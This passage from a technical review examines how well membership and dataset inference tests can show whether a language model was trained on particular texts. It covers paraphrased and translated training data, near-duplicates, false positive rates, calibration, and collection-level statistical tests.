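Yin and colleagues paraphrased only the text they gave to the attack, long after the models' developers had finished training. The small drops suggest that an auditor who has only a reworded copy of a text can still detect training on the original. The experiment did not test whether an auditor can detect training on a paraphrase.

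The paraphrasing covered both members and non-members, which avoids a possible confound. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) found that many membership attacks unintentionally detect machine-written text. If an auditor compared original members with machine-paraphrased non-members, an attack could succeed just by distinguishing human prose from machine prose.

The Dolma3 result is also less impressive than it looks because dates could distinguish members from non-members, as in WikiMIA. The members were arXiv papers from a collection that ends in April 2023, and the non-members were much later papers. BookMIA has the same weakness because its non-members come from newer books. On the harder Wikipedia set, which controls for dates best, the AUC was only about 0.6.

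Two other experiments did test training on paraphrases. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Tulu 2 7B, an open model, for one epoch on a mixture in which 10% of the data was maths problems with solutions. They used either the original problems or paraphrases of them, then tested for the originals.

| Attack | Olympiad problems, trained on originals | Olympiad problems, trained on paraphrases | AIME problems, trained on originals | AIME problems, trained on paraphrases |
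|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADRA+ | 0.705 | 0.685 | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| Loss compared with a reference model | 0.703 | 0.601 | 0.678 | 0.584 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.602 | 0.529 | 0.783 | 0.732 |
| Loss | 0.537 | 0.496 | 0.711 | 0.668 |

Paraphrasing weakened every loss-based attack and hardly affected ADRA+. This is some of the better evidence that a detector can still work after rewording, but the experiments were very small. Each run on the olympiad problems used 32 members and 32 non-members, and each run on AIME, a US school competition, used 16 of each. An AUC from one run of that size is typically off by about 0.07, so the differences of 0.02 or less for ADRA+ are too small to distinguish from noise. The AIME members and non-members also came from different years, with members from 2021 to 2024 and non-members all from 2025.

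Maths problems are probably an easy case too, because the paraphrases kept most of the formulas and so preserved more of the exact text than a reworded novel would. Yin and colleagues also report only AUCs, not true positive rates at a low false positive rate, and an AUC of 0.69 is not encouraging.

ADRA scored highest on distillation, with AUCs of 0.98 for a student of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.85 for a student of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The members and non-members were the two teachers' answers to the same questions, so ADRA may have succeeded because the student had learned its teacher's writing style.

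### Translated text

Translation changes nearly every word. The clearest evidence on it comes from benchmark contamination, where researchers can see whether a model's scores rise.

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two multilingual models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B, for 36 epochs on test questions translated into one of seven languages, then tested them on the English originals. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama's accuracy rose from 64% to between 65% and 81%, depending on the language. On MathQA, a set of maths problems, it rose from 42% to between 82% and 95%. Results on the third benchmark, a science exam, were erratic, and some models did worse than before training on the translations, perhaps because the translations were poor.

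Three existing detectors found almost no sign of training on translated test questions. One checks whether the model prefers the questions in their published order. It flagged one of the 42 models trained on translations, fewer than the two or so expected by chance at its threshold of 0.05, and only two of the six trained on the English originals. The other two detectors test whether the model can reproduce missing answer options. One of them clearly detected most of the training on English questions, but models trained on translations reproduced even less of the English wording than the untouched models did.

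Yao and colleagues' test replaces each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This should make the question easier, because most of the new options have nothing to do with it. On MMLU, the accuracy of a Llama model that had not been trained on translations rose from 64% to 90%. A model that has memorised which answers are correct may recognise all four options. The version trained on a Spanish translation fell from 81% to 63%. In 41 of 42 cases, the model trained on translations gained less than the same model without that training.

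An outside auditor doesn't have that counterpart. When Yao and colleagues applied the test to public models, they compared the models with one another and named Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, as possibly contaminated on MMLU. But Phi-2 scored 24% on the original questions and 25% on the altered ones, about what guessing among four options would give, so it may have been unable to take the test in that format. The method also needs multiple-choice options, so it can't be used on a novel.

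Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, also found that test accuracy can rise without Min-K%++ detecting the contamination. They fine-tuned four small open models on English training questions plus Arabic translations of some or all of the MMLU test questions. With all translations included, accuracy on the English test rose for every model, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral 7B and by 2.8 to 9.9 points for the others. Min-K%++ had AUCs between 0.33 and 0.44, all worse than guessing.

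Abbas and colleagues propose asking each question in English, Arabic and French and measuring how often the model gives the same answer in all three. A model guessing at random among four options would do this on one question in 16. Agreement rose sharply for three of the models but only from 0.24 to 0.31 for Mistral, which had gained the most accuracy. Gemma's agreement reached 0.85 while its English accuracy was only 28%, so most of that agreement was probably on wrong answers. A model that always chose the first option or knew the subject well would also give the same answer in all three languages. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge such alternative explanations and call the method a diagnostic, not a membership test. The models that received translations also trained more overall, which could explain part of the change.

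Training on translations in one direction can help a model translate in others. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) studied Bloomz, a multilingual model whose documented fine-tuning data includes the FLORES translation benchmark. Bloomz did moderately well in directions it had never seen in training, mainly because it had memorised sentences in the target language. At least one side of the translation was still verbatim, so wording-based tests have text to match.

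### Summaries and questions and answers

The same problem is worse for text that has changed form. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* gives an example from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, in which the task is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training corpus contained a function that does this, with different code and a short description of its inputs and outputs. A model that learns from that function is prepared for the MBPP problem, though the two have very little text in common.

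Every MBPP problem had at least one match of this kind in the part of the corpus that the researchers searched, as did 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best single decontamination filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces matches, and all the filters together removed 10.9%. Together, the filters removed only 0.6% of the MBPP matches.

The researchers then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On MBPP, accuracy rose by 7 points on the questions left out of training and by 2 points on the others. An auditor who expected larger gains on questions whose reworked versions were in the training data would find no difference on MuSR and would pick the wrong half on MBPP.

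These gains don't come from training on similar topics. Fine-tuning on the most similar non-matching text in the corpus barely changed MuSR scores. Fine-tuning with matches mixed in at the rate estimated for the real corpus, about 4 in every 10,000 items, still raised accuracy on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

There is less evidence about summaries. Yao and colleagues count summaries as a form of contamination, but they trained only on translations. Ertan and colleagues' paraphrases without facts or structure are nearly the opposite of summaries, because they cover the whole text but drop the names and numbers that a good summary would keep. Neither study ran a direct test, which would turn a random half of a set of articles into summaries or question-and-answer pairs, train on them, and then score all the original articles.

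### What a negative result is worth

An auditor can work out how much a negative result should change the probability that a developer used a text:

odds after = odds before × (1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

The table assumes that the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the text was in the training data, and that the test has a 1% false positive rate. It uses Ertan and colleagues' results for the ratio attack on Wikipedia articles and, for pre-training, the 3.8% from Banaei and colleagues.

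| How the developer used the text | Members caught | Probability of use after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Once in pre-training, verbatim | 3.8% | 49% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, verbatim | 16.4% | 46% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, paraphrased | 7.3% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning, paraphrased | 88.7% | 10% |
| Full fine-tuning, paraphrased without facts or structure | 18.4% | 45% |

Only one of these negative results should change anyone's view, and the auditor usually can't tell which row applies. The developer knows whether it reworded the text and how it trained the model, but those are the facts in dispute. So when rewording is possible, a negative result is almost no evidence that a book was excluded. At most, it is evidence against heavy fine-tuning on the book or a close paraphrase.

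A developer that cites a negative test result in its defence could make that result more convincing by running the same test on a copy of its model deliberately trained on a paraphrase of the book. If the test misses the paraphrase in that copy, the negative result doesn't help show whether the developer used one.

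## Why can a positive result be wrong?

A negative result is weak evidence when the developer may have reworded the text. A positive result should be stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how often the test flags texts that the developer never used. A lawyer who presents a positive result from a test with a 1% false positive rate is arguing that the result would be very unlikely if the developer had not trained on a particular novel. However, nobody has a good way to measure that rate for a commercial model.

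### A rate that nobody can measure

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Under their definition, in which the developer flips a coin to decide whether to delete a text x before training, the false positive rate is a probability over models:

false positive rate = P(the test flags x on a model trained on the corpus without x)

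To estimate a test's false positive rate, the accuser would train many models on the corpus without the text x, run the test on each, and count how often it flags x. Researchers can do this with small models and data they control, and Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound in that setting. For a commercial model, the accuser has neither the corpus nor the training procedure, and could not afford to train even one copy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot prove that such a model was trained on a given text.

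Accusers usually estimate the false positive rate indirectly, for example by running the test on texts published after the model's cutoff date, which cannot be in the corpus, and counting how many it flags. This varies the text and holds the model fixed, but the false positive rate is defined for a fixed text across models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues show that the two rates can differ widely. Suppose models trained without a text x have a loss of 0 on x half the time and 1 the other half, perhaps because of random choices in training, and always have a loss of 1 on every later text. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would have a measured false positive rate of 0 on the later texts, but its real rate on x would be 50%. Later texts also differ from earlier ones in subject and style, which is how a word-counting classifier could beat the best attack on WikiMIA.

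Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date removes most of that difference. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues did this for OpenLLaMA, an open model with a February 2023 cutoff, by comparing arXiv papers from the month before with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. But an author can use this method only for texts that appeared shortly before the cutoff. Those texts are also poor targets, because other sites have had little time to copy them and the developer may have collected that source a year earlier. Some of the later papers may be in the training data too, since some developers add newer text without changing the official date.

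Third, an author can compare the published text with unpublished drafts. If the author had picked the published version at random from 100 equally good ones, and that choice had not influenced the model, the published version would have the lowest loss only 1% of the time. Real drafts are usually worse than the final version, so the choice isn't random. Zhang and colleagues think a much bigger problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write.

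In one hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was as likely to appear as "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books and trains only on permissively licensed text such as Wikipedia. The model would very likely still assign a lower loss to the published chapters than to the same chapters with "Leo Osborne" in them, because Wikipedia has plenty of pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would therefore wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the books. A fair comparison would require replacing every mention of Harry Potter on the web, undoing the books' wider influence, and retraining the model.

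Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem: random strings planted in a text, statistical watermarks, and long verbatim passages that the model produces.

### Can better calibration fix this?

Several groups have tried to get a reliable error rate without retraining. Niu and colleagues compute a p-value as Chen and Du did for distillation, but they compare a suspect text with calibration texts, which the auditor knows are outside the corpus, instead of a suspect model with innocent ones. With 99 calibration texts, a suspect text that outscores all of them gets a p-value of 0.01. They prove that an unused text will get a p-value this low at most 1% of the time, provided that unused texts and calibration texts are exchangeable, meaning that swapping one for the other would not change the probabilities of the scores.

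The guarantee covers texts from a population with the model held fixed, so it doesn't give the rate that Zhang and colleagues define. That probably isn't a serious problem, because a court would mostly want to know how often the test wrongly flags texts like the one in dispute. Zhang and colleagues accept a rate of this kind when the accuser chose the text at random before publication. It is harder to decide which texts are like the one in dispute. An author who sues is likely to be better known than most, with more reviews and quotations online, and the calibration texts would need to match that too.

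Niu and colleagues also prove that if exchangeability holds only approximately, the false positive rate rises by at most δ. They define δ as the largest amount by which the real probability of any event involving the scores could differ from its probability under exact exchangeability. A δ of 0.05 would raise a guaranteed limit of 1% to 6%. An auditor cannot observe δ, because that would require knowing how the disputed texts would have scored if the developer had not used them. Because δ covers the scores of all the documents together, small differences between individual documents can also add up. In Niu and colleagues' own test on books, the presumed members are 105 books published by 2021 and the non-members are 60 books from 2023, so the comparison again relies on later texts.

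Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, agree that a rigorous test of a single text is intractable for large models. They instead control the expected share of wrong entries in a list of flagged texts. With a target of 5% on WikiMIA, their lists for Pythia-1.4B averaged 4.94% wrong entries, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. But they drew the calibration texts and the non-members under test from the same pool, which ensured that the two matched. They suggest that auditors could calibrate on articles written after the model's training cutoff. An accuser's candidates would be older, so any that the model wasn't trained on would differ in date from the calibration articles, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

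Another approach adjusts for the differences between members and non-members. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat inclusion in the corpus like a medical treatment that was not assigned at random. This works only if the auditor has measured everything that affects both a text's chance of inclusion and its score, and if every kind of text could have been either included or left out. If all the members date from before 2017 and all the non-members from after 2022, there are no old non-members to compare with the old members, and adjustment cannot solve this. The method also estimates average effects across many texts. An accuser usually needs the effect of including one particular text, which Even and colleagues say cannot be identified.

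In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) estimate how a model would score a text if it had not been trained on it, using the model's scores on similar examples. Their method needs no extra models, but they tested it only on image classifiers. Zhang and Tramèr also co-wrote the paper arguing that membership inference cannot prove training.

The argument against membership inference is weakest when a developer has published its data and recipe, because an auditor can then train a close reference model. Even so, Banaei and colleagues had to search 8.3 tebibytes of AI2's published data to check that their non-members were absent. They removed 156 candidates that shared a run of at least 40 words with the corpus, and say that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. An outsider cannot run this search on a private corpus.

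### When a relative of the text was in the corpus

Retraining the model without an article wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the corpus would still contain copies that other sites published, and a model trained on those copies may predict the article very well.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) described an early form of this problem, using images, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. Tests with a low overall false positive rate often flagged non-members that resembled a member, sometimes at several thousand times the overall rate. They imagine a trial in which the auditor gives the judge a list of flagged items. The accused developer then finds new items that closely resemble those on the list and could not have been in its training data. If the test flags them too, the judge dismisses the case. They compare this with firearm matching, where early studies always included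 the right gun among the options and reported a false positive rate of 0.02%. In a study that didn't always include the right gun, the rate was 1.5%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, measured the effect on language models. They call a text's near-duplicates its family, and separate four possible worlds:

| Exact text in the corpus? | Near-duplicates in the corpus? | Correct answer to "did the developer train on this text?" |
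|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

The usual test compares the first two rows and sets its threshold using the first. "Not used" also covers the third row, so the test's worst-case false positive rate is the larger of its rates in the first and third rows. Setting the threshold on the first row puts no limit on the rate in the third. If a is the rate in the first row, b the rate in the third, and π the share of unused texts that have near-duplicates in the corpus, then

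overall false positive rate = (1 − π) × a + π × b

For example, if a is 1%, b is 80% and π is 10%, the overall rate is 8.9%. The arithmetic is the same for any test, so the important question is how large b is in practice.

Liu, Liu and colleagues took 200 passages with natural near-duplicates in CC-News, a public collection of news articles, and 100 passages without any. They fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia-2.8B, half with the near-duplicates and half without, and randomly chose which of the exact passages to include for each copy. They then ran LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, with thresholds from models that had seen neither the passage nor its near-duplicates. The table shows how often tests flagged passages that were absent from training when their near-duplicates were present.

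| Texts, model and relatives | Nominal false positive rate | Absent texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CC-News, Pythia-2.8B, natural near-duplicates | 1% | 99.70% |
| The same, with one threshold for all texts | 1% | 61.01% |
| WikiText, GPT-2, natural near-duplicates | 1% | 81.00% |
| CC-News, Qwen3.5-2B with low-rank fine-tuning, near-duplicates with similarity below 0.8 | 5% | 37% |
| CC-News, Pythia-2.8B, paraphrases with little shared wording | 5% | 10% |

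The near-duplicates caused the failure, since the tests worked roughly as intended on texts without them. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the false-positive rate was 1.40% before the near-duplicates went into training. On CC-News, passages with no near-duplicates had a false-positive rate of 1.2% at a nominal 5%.

Removing near-duplicates before training did not prevent these false positives. Liu, Liu and colleagues deleted near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.8 or more, the threshold Microsoft AI uses, and retrained the model. This filter keeps passages with a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7. When an absent passage's closest relatives in the training data were in that range, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate still flagged it 92% of the time.

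For the paraphrase test, another model rewrote each passage, and the researchers kept the eight versions that shared the least wording with it, with an average wording similarity of only 0.01. The resulting rate of 10% is twice the nominal rate but far below the others, so a test like this could easily flag a developer that trained on a reprint and miss one that trained on a paraphrase. Paraphrases were easier to detect after heavier training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 for several epochs on news items from another collection, they could detect paraphrases with an AUC of 0.89, in line with the strong signal that Ertan and colleagues found after full fine-tuning.

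These experiments fine-tuned small models, a setting where the test is almost perfect on texts with no related texts in the training data. A single reprint among trillions of pre-training tokens would probably have much less effect. But popular stories appear many times, and repetition made documents much easier to detect in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. If near-duplicates have nearly the same effect as exact copies, the test could easily flag an article that the model never saw because it trained on dozens of reprints. Neither study tested this directly.

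An auditor could in principle train the reference models on the near-duplicates too. In the CC-News experiment, the exact passage still left some trace of its own when its near-duplicates were present, with an AUC of 0.75. But finding all the near-duplicates is difficult. When the reference models were trained on only one of a passage's eight near-duplicates, a test meant to flag 5% of absent passages flagged 70%. With two, it flagged 19%, and with four, 6%. The auditor could instead set a threshold strict enough for the worst case, but this reduced the test's detection rate for used passages without near-duplicates from 34% to zero.

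Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors not say whether a model trained on an exact text unless they can rule out near-duplicates. Auditors can still report that the model was exposed to the family of texts that includes the passage and its near-duplicates. On CC-News, their test detected this exposure with an AUC of 0.98 even though the exact passage was absent. This seems right, though it will disappoint anyone who needs to prove that a developer copied a particular file.

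### "This file" and "this content"

Claiming that a file was not used in training is different from claiming that its content was not used, and the two claims need different tests. A developer that trained on another site's reprint of a newspaper article can truthfully say that it never trained on the newspaper's page, but not that it never trained on the article.

To test the claim about the content, the auditor should compare the model with reference models trained on neither the article nor any of its near-duplicates. A positive result is then evidence against the claim, whichever copy the developer used. To test the claim about the file, the auditor needs reference models that were trained on the reprints, so that only the newspaper's own page could explain a difference. If the reprint is identical to the original, this comparison fails too, because the model learned from the same words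 either way, and only records of what the developer collected could settle the question.

A claim about content also has to define which texts count as that content. Most people would count an article reprinted under a new headline as the same content, but wouldn't count a Wikipedia page about Harry Potter as the content of the books. A detailed chapter-by-chapter summary is less clear. The auditor and the developer should agree on the definition before running the test, because it determines which texts the reference models can be trained on.

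### How many accusations would be wrong?

Even when a test's false positive rate is accurate, most of its positive results can be wrong. Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, of which the developer used 100, and the test has a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the test will wrongly flag 9 of the 900 unused works. If it detects fewer than 9 of the 100 used works, most of its positive results will be false.

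| | True positive rate of 6% | True positive rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Used works flagged, out of 100 | 6 | 2 |
| Unused works flagged, out of 900 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 40% | 18% |

These true positive rates are realistic for pre-training, going by Banaei and colleagues' results for texts that appeared once.

If the true positive rate stayed at 6%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for nine in ten accusations to be right. Showing that a test had reached that rate would also be hard, because even zero false alarms on 4,000 known non-members would only just support the claim at 95% confidence.

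Near-duplicates make this worse. Suppose a tenth of the works, used and unused alike, have near-duplicates in the corpus, and the test flags 16% of those works whether or not the developer used them. The test would then flag about 7 works correctly and 22 wrongly, so only about a quarter of the accusations would be right. Liu, Liu and colleagues found the 16% rate for Qwen3.5-2B at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, with near-duplicates below the 0.8 threshold.

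Even a much better test can return mostly false positives when the search is larger. Liu, Zeng and colleagues consider an audit of a million candidates that include 1,000 members. A test with an 80% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 800 members and 999 non-members, so 55.5% of the flagged candidates would be false positives.

Their method is meant to prevent this. It builds on a standard procedure that sorts the p-values of all m candidates and flags the k smallest, where k is the largest number that satisfies

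k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k / m) × target share of wrong entries

This rule keeps the list mostly correct, but it leaves most of the used works off. Suppose the publisher tests its 1,000 works with a target of 10%. With 99 calibration texts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 100 works reached it. The test with a 6% true positive rate would produce about 15. More calibration texts would allow smaller p-values, but only works with extreme enough scores would get them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues improve on this by estimating how many of the candidates are members. Even so, with a target of 10%, they identified only a few percent of the members in their tests on GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters.

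Evidence from outside the test can help more than a better score. If documents showed that the developer had downloaded a collection containing all 1,000 works and used about half of them, the same test with a 6% true positive rate would flag 30 works correctly and 5 wrongly. About 86% of the flags would be correct, but the test would still miss 470 of the 500 used works.

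## Is testing a whole dataset more reliable than testing one document?

For a publisher with 1,000 articles, evidence that a developer used a good share of them could be enough to start a negotiation or a lawsuit, even if it doesn't show which ones. Dataset inference pools weak evidence from many texts, so it can detect training even when each text alone provides almost no evidence. But it relies on comparison texts that the developer didn't use, and pooling also magnifies any other difference between those texts and the publisher's.

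### From stolen classifiers to language models

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the method to catch stolen image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Training tends to push a classifier's training images away from the borders between categories. The owner therefore tests whether its private training images and other images differ in their average distance from the suspect model's borders. If the suspect model returns only labels, the owner estimates each distance by adding noise to the image until the label changes and counting the steps. In experiments, owners could claim theft with over 99% confidence after revealing only 50 images, even when the thief had distilled the owner's model without access to its training data.

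Testing a whole dataset is more reliable because it pools evidence from many examples. In a simplified mathematical model with 50,000 training examples, Maini and colleagues calculated that a guess about whether one example was used in training would be right about 53% of the time, while the pooled test would almost never be wrong.

That calculation depends on its assumptions. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a noisier version of the same setting, the test could wrongly flag a model that hadn't used the owner's data 31% of the time, even if the owner revealed 10,000 examples. The paper also reports false positives on real classifiers whose developers had used different data from the same source.

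Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted the method to language models:

1. The owner supplies the suspect texts and a held-out set of similar texts that the developer cannot have seen. They suggest unpublished drafts, although these tend to be worse than the published versions.
2. The auditor splits both sets in half. For every text in the first halves, the auditor computes 52 membership scores, including loss, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models. A linear regression then learns which scores best separate the two sets.
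3. The regression turns each text in the second halves into a single number.
4. A t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, checks whether the suspect texts look more like members than the held-out texts do.

The regression is used because no single score worked on every kind of text. One score that did well on philosophy papers had an AUC below 0.5 on medical abstracts.

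The researchers tested the method on Pythia models and 20 subsets of the Pile. With 1,000 texts in each group, the p-value for training texts was below their threshold of 0.1 on every subset, and about 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. When they compared two halves of the texts not used in training, every p-value was above 0.5.

The second result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers repeated each test with ten random splits and combined the p-values as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀). This raises the p-value, so ten runs that each gave 0.07 would combine to 0.52. Also, with only 20 subsets, zero false alarms is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 14%.

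### What pooling does to a weak signal

Suppose the scores in each set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the suspect texts score higher by d on average. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, corresponds to a d of about 0.11. With n texts on each side, the expected test statistic is

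z = d × √(n / 2)

A one-sided test at the 5% level flags the collection when z exceeds 1.645.

| Texts on each side | Expected z | Chance of flagging the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | Nearly 100% |

Now suppose the developer used none of the texts, but the held-out texts are slightly harder to predict, which produces the same gap of 0.11 and leaves every number in the table unchanged. With 1,000 texts on each side, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would wrongly flag the developer 77% of the time. Adding more texts raises this rate, because the test becomes more likely to detect the difference between the two sets but still doesn't show what caused it.

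Real mismatches can be much larger than 0.11. Maini and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles left out of Pythia's training with articles written after 2023, so neither set contained members. Min-K% still separated them with an AUC of about 0.7. In the normal example, that AUC corresponds to a gap of 0.74, and about 20 texts on each side would usually be enough for a false accusation.

### One blogger's posts

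Taking both sets from the same author's work does not always prevent this. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They ran the 2024 method on posts that the model had not trained on, using other unused posts as the held-out set. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages from each post and below 0.001 with ten or more, so every one of these results would have been a false accusation. The two sets were hard to tell apart by their text, since a classifier trained to do so had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59.

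Zhao and colleagues attribute the error to the different subjects of individual posts. This is probably right, but because of the shuffling, one set got more of the predictable subjects only by chance. The test then treated 25 passages from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence. Counting each post once would probably have removed much of the error but left a much smaller sample.

### Generating the held-out set

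Zhao and colleagues propose having a model write the held-out texts. They first asked GPT-4 for paraphrases, but a classifier distinguished these from the originals with an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

The final method cuts the author's documents into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes a generator, Llama 3 8B, on some of them. The generator is then given the beginning of each remaining passage and writes an ending. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated endings the held-out set. The same classifier barely distinguished the two sets, with an AUC of 0.52.

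Even this small difference could cause false positives, so the method corrects for it with two classifiers. The first learns to tell generated endings from real ones using only the text. The second also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the developer never trained on the author's work, the second classifier should perform little better than the first.

Suppose the text classifier gives a generated ending a 52% probability of being generated and the real ending 48%, a gap of 4 points. If the second classifier gives them 56% and 45%, its gap is 11 points, and the test attributes the extra 7 points to training. A t-test then checks whether the second classifier's gap is larger on average across 1,000 pairs of endings.

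On the blogger's posts, the p-value was 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for unused ones. On subsets of the Pile, tested with a Pythia model of about a billion parameters, members had p-values of 0.04 or less and no non-member fell below the 0.05 threshold. Zhao and colleagues write that all non-members had p-values above 0.1, but their results include some closer to the threshold: 0.06 for Stack Exchange, 0.07 for GitHub and for European Parliament proceedings, and 0.09 for legal texts. At the 2024 method's threshold of 0.1, these four would have been false positives. Without the correction, unused texts had p-values below 0.001.

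### From passages to documents to collections

Niu and colleagues treat each document as one unit of evidence, however many passages it contains, which avoids counting related passages as independent. Their framework produces a verdict on each document, a verdict on the collection, and a list of suspect documents.

The auditor first computes several scores for each passage, such as perplexity and Min-K%, and combines them into one with a logistic regression. To fit the regression, the auditor needs some documents already known to be members or non-members, and known members of a private corpus are hard to get without the developer's help. The auditor then gives each passage a p-value based on how many passages from known non-members score at least as high.

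The Cauchy method combines the p-values of a document's J passages:

T = (1/J) × Σ cot(πp)

The cotangent is very large when p is close to 0 and is zero when p is 0.5, so one very suspicious passage can dominate the score. Suppose document A has one passage with a p-value of 0.001 and seven at 0.5, while all eight passages of document B are at 0.2. The average p-value is 0.44 for A and 0.20 for B, so averaging makes B look more suspicious. The Cauchy score is about 40 for A and 1.4 for B. The Cauchy score therefore suits a corpus that contains only a few quoted paragraphs of a long paper. To get the document's p-value, the auditor then compares T with the scores of calibration documents, which are known non-members.

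For the verdict on the collection, the auditor converts the document scores to a scale from 0 to 1, where low values are more suspicious, and computes the energy statistic:

E = 2 × mean|U − V| − mean|U − U′| − mean|V − V′|

U and U′ are scores from the suspect collection, and V and V′ are scores from the calibration documents. E is zero when the two distributions are identical. If two suspect documents score 0.1 and 0.2 and two calibration documents score 0.5 and 0.7, E is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75, counting each document's zero distance from itself. Swapping the labels of the documents that scored 0.2 and 0.5 lowers E to 0.15. The software shuffles the labels many times, and if 4 of 999 shuffles give an E at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 4) / (1 + 999), or 0.005.

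Unlike a t-test, the energy test can detect a difference in spread or shape when the averages are equal. But it doesn't show the direction of the difference, so a collection that the model predicts unusually badly can also produce a positive result. An auditor should check which set looks more like training data before accusing anyone.

The list of suspect documents comes from the standard procedure for limiting the share of wrong entries, here to 10%. Niu and colleagues tested all three outputs on scientific papers that Pythia-6.9B had seen in pre-training, on synthetic Cosmopedia texts used to fine-tune a smaller Pythia for ten epochs, and on medical questions and answers used to fine-tune a Llama model for two epochs. Their book study tested only verdicts on single books. The last two columns below show results for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of them members.

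| Texts | AUC for one document | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate | Collections flagged | Members on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.755 | 15.6% | About 75–100% | Under 10% |
| Cosmopedia | 0.848 | 15.2% | 96.7–100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | 0.970 | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

The energy test flagged every collection of 100 scientific papers, while the list included fewer than a tenth of the papers that the model had trained on. The collection test weakens when few of the documents were in the training data. It flagged between 9% and 26% of Cosmopedia collections in which only 10% of the documents were training data.

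The result for scientific papers is surprisingly good for pre-training data, given that perplexity alone had an AUC of 0.53. Most of the improvement came from the regression, since averaging its output over the passages already gave an AUC of 0.76. The Cauchy method raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 7.4% to 15.6%. The regression may have learned some difference between the papers used in training and those held back, and a blind baseline on the same papers would help to show how much this affected the result.

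The guarantees still require unused suspect documents and calibration documents to be exchangeable. For the list, this must hold even after accounting for the members' scores. Even a change in length can matter. When Niu and colleagues calibrated the medical test with more long answers, the share of wrong entries on the list rose above the 10% limit for collections with few members.

### Testing with generated text, or with the weights

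The methods above need token probabilities, which most commercial services restrict. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses only generated answers, but the dataset must consist of questions with answers. The auditor takes five open models that never trained on the dataset and fine-tunes a copy of each on it. The auditor keeps the questions on which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers much closer to the dataset's own, then checks whether the suspect model's answers to them are closer to the fine-tuned copies' answers or the original models' answers.

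The comparison with originals matters because a model that wasn't trained on the dataset can still give the expected answer. In one test, GPT-3.5 nearly matched the dataset's answer on 620 of 9,157 questions before any fine-tuning and on 1,490 after it.

Across four datasets, the method classified all 80 trained and all 80 untrained models correctly. In a harder test that checked for use of one half of a dataset, it wrongly flagged 5 of 100 models trained on the other half, so it sometimes mistakes use of very similar data for use of the dataset itself. It also failed when the developer trained on less than half of the dataset.

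Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, instead fine-tune the suspect model through the interface that some companies sell. They expect fine-tuning on part of a dataset to change the model's outputs more if the model had trained on that dataset before. They compare this change with the one caused by fine-tuning on a dataset known to be unused. For Pythia-410M, their score separated used from unused Pile subsets with an AUC of 0.98. In the same comparison, the 2024 method had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.93 on four models, while its original paper reported perfect separation.

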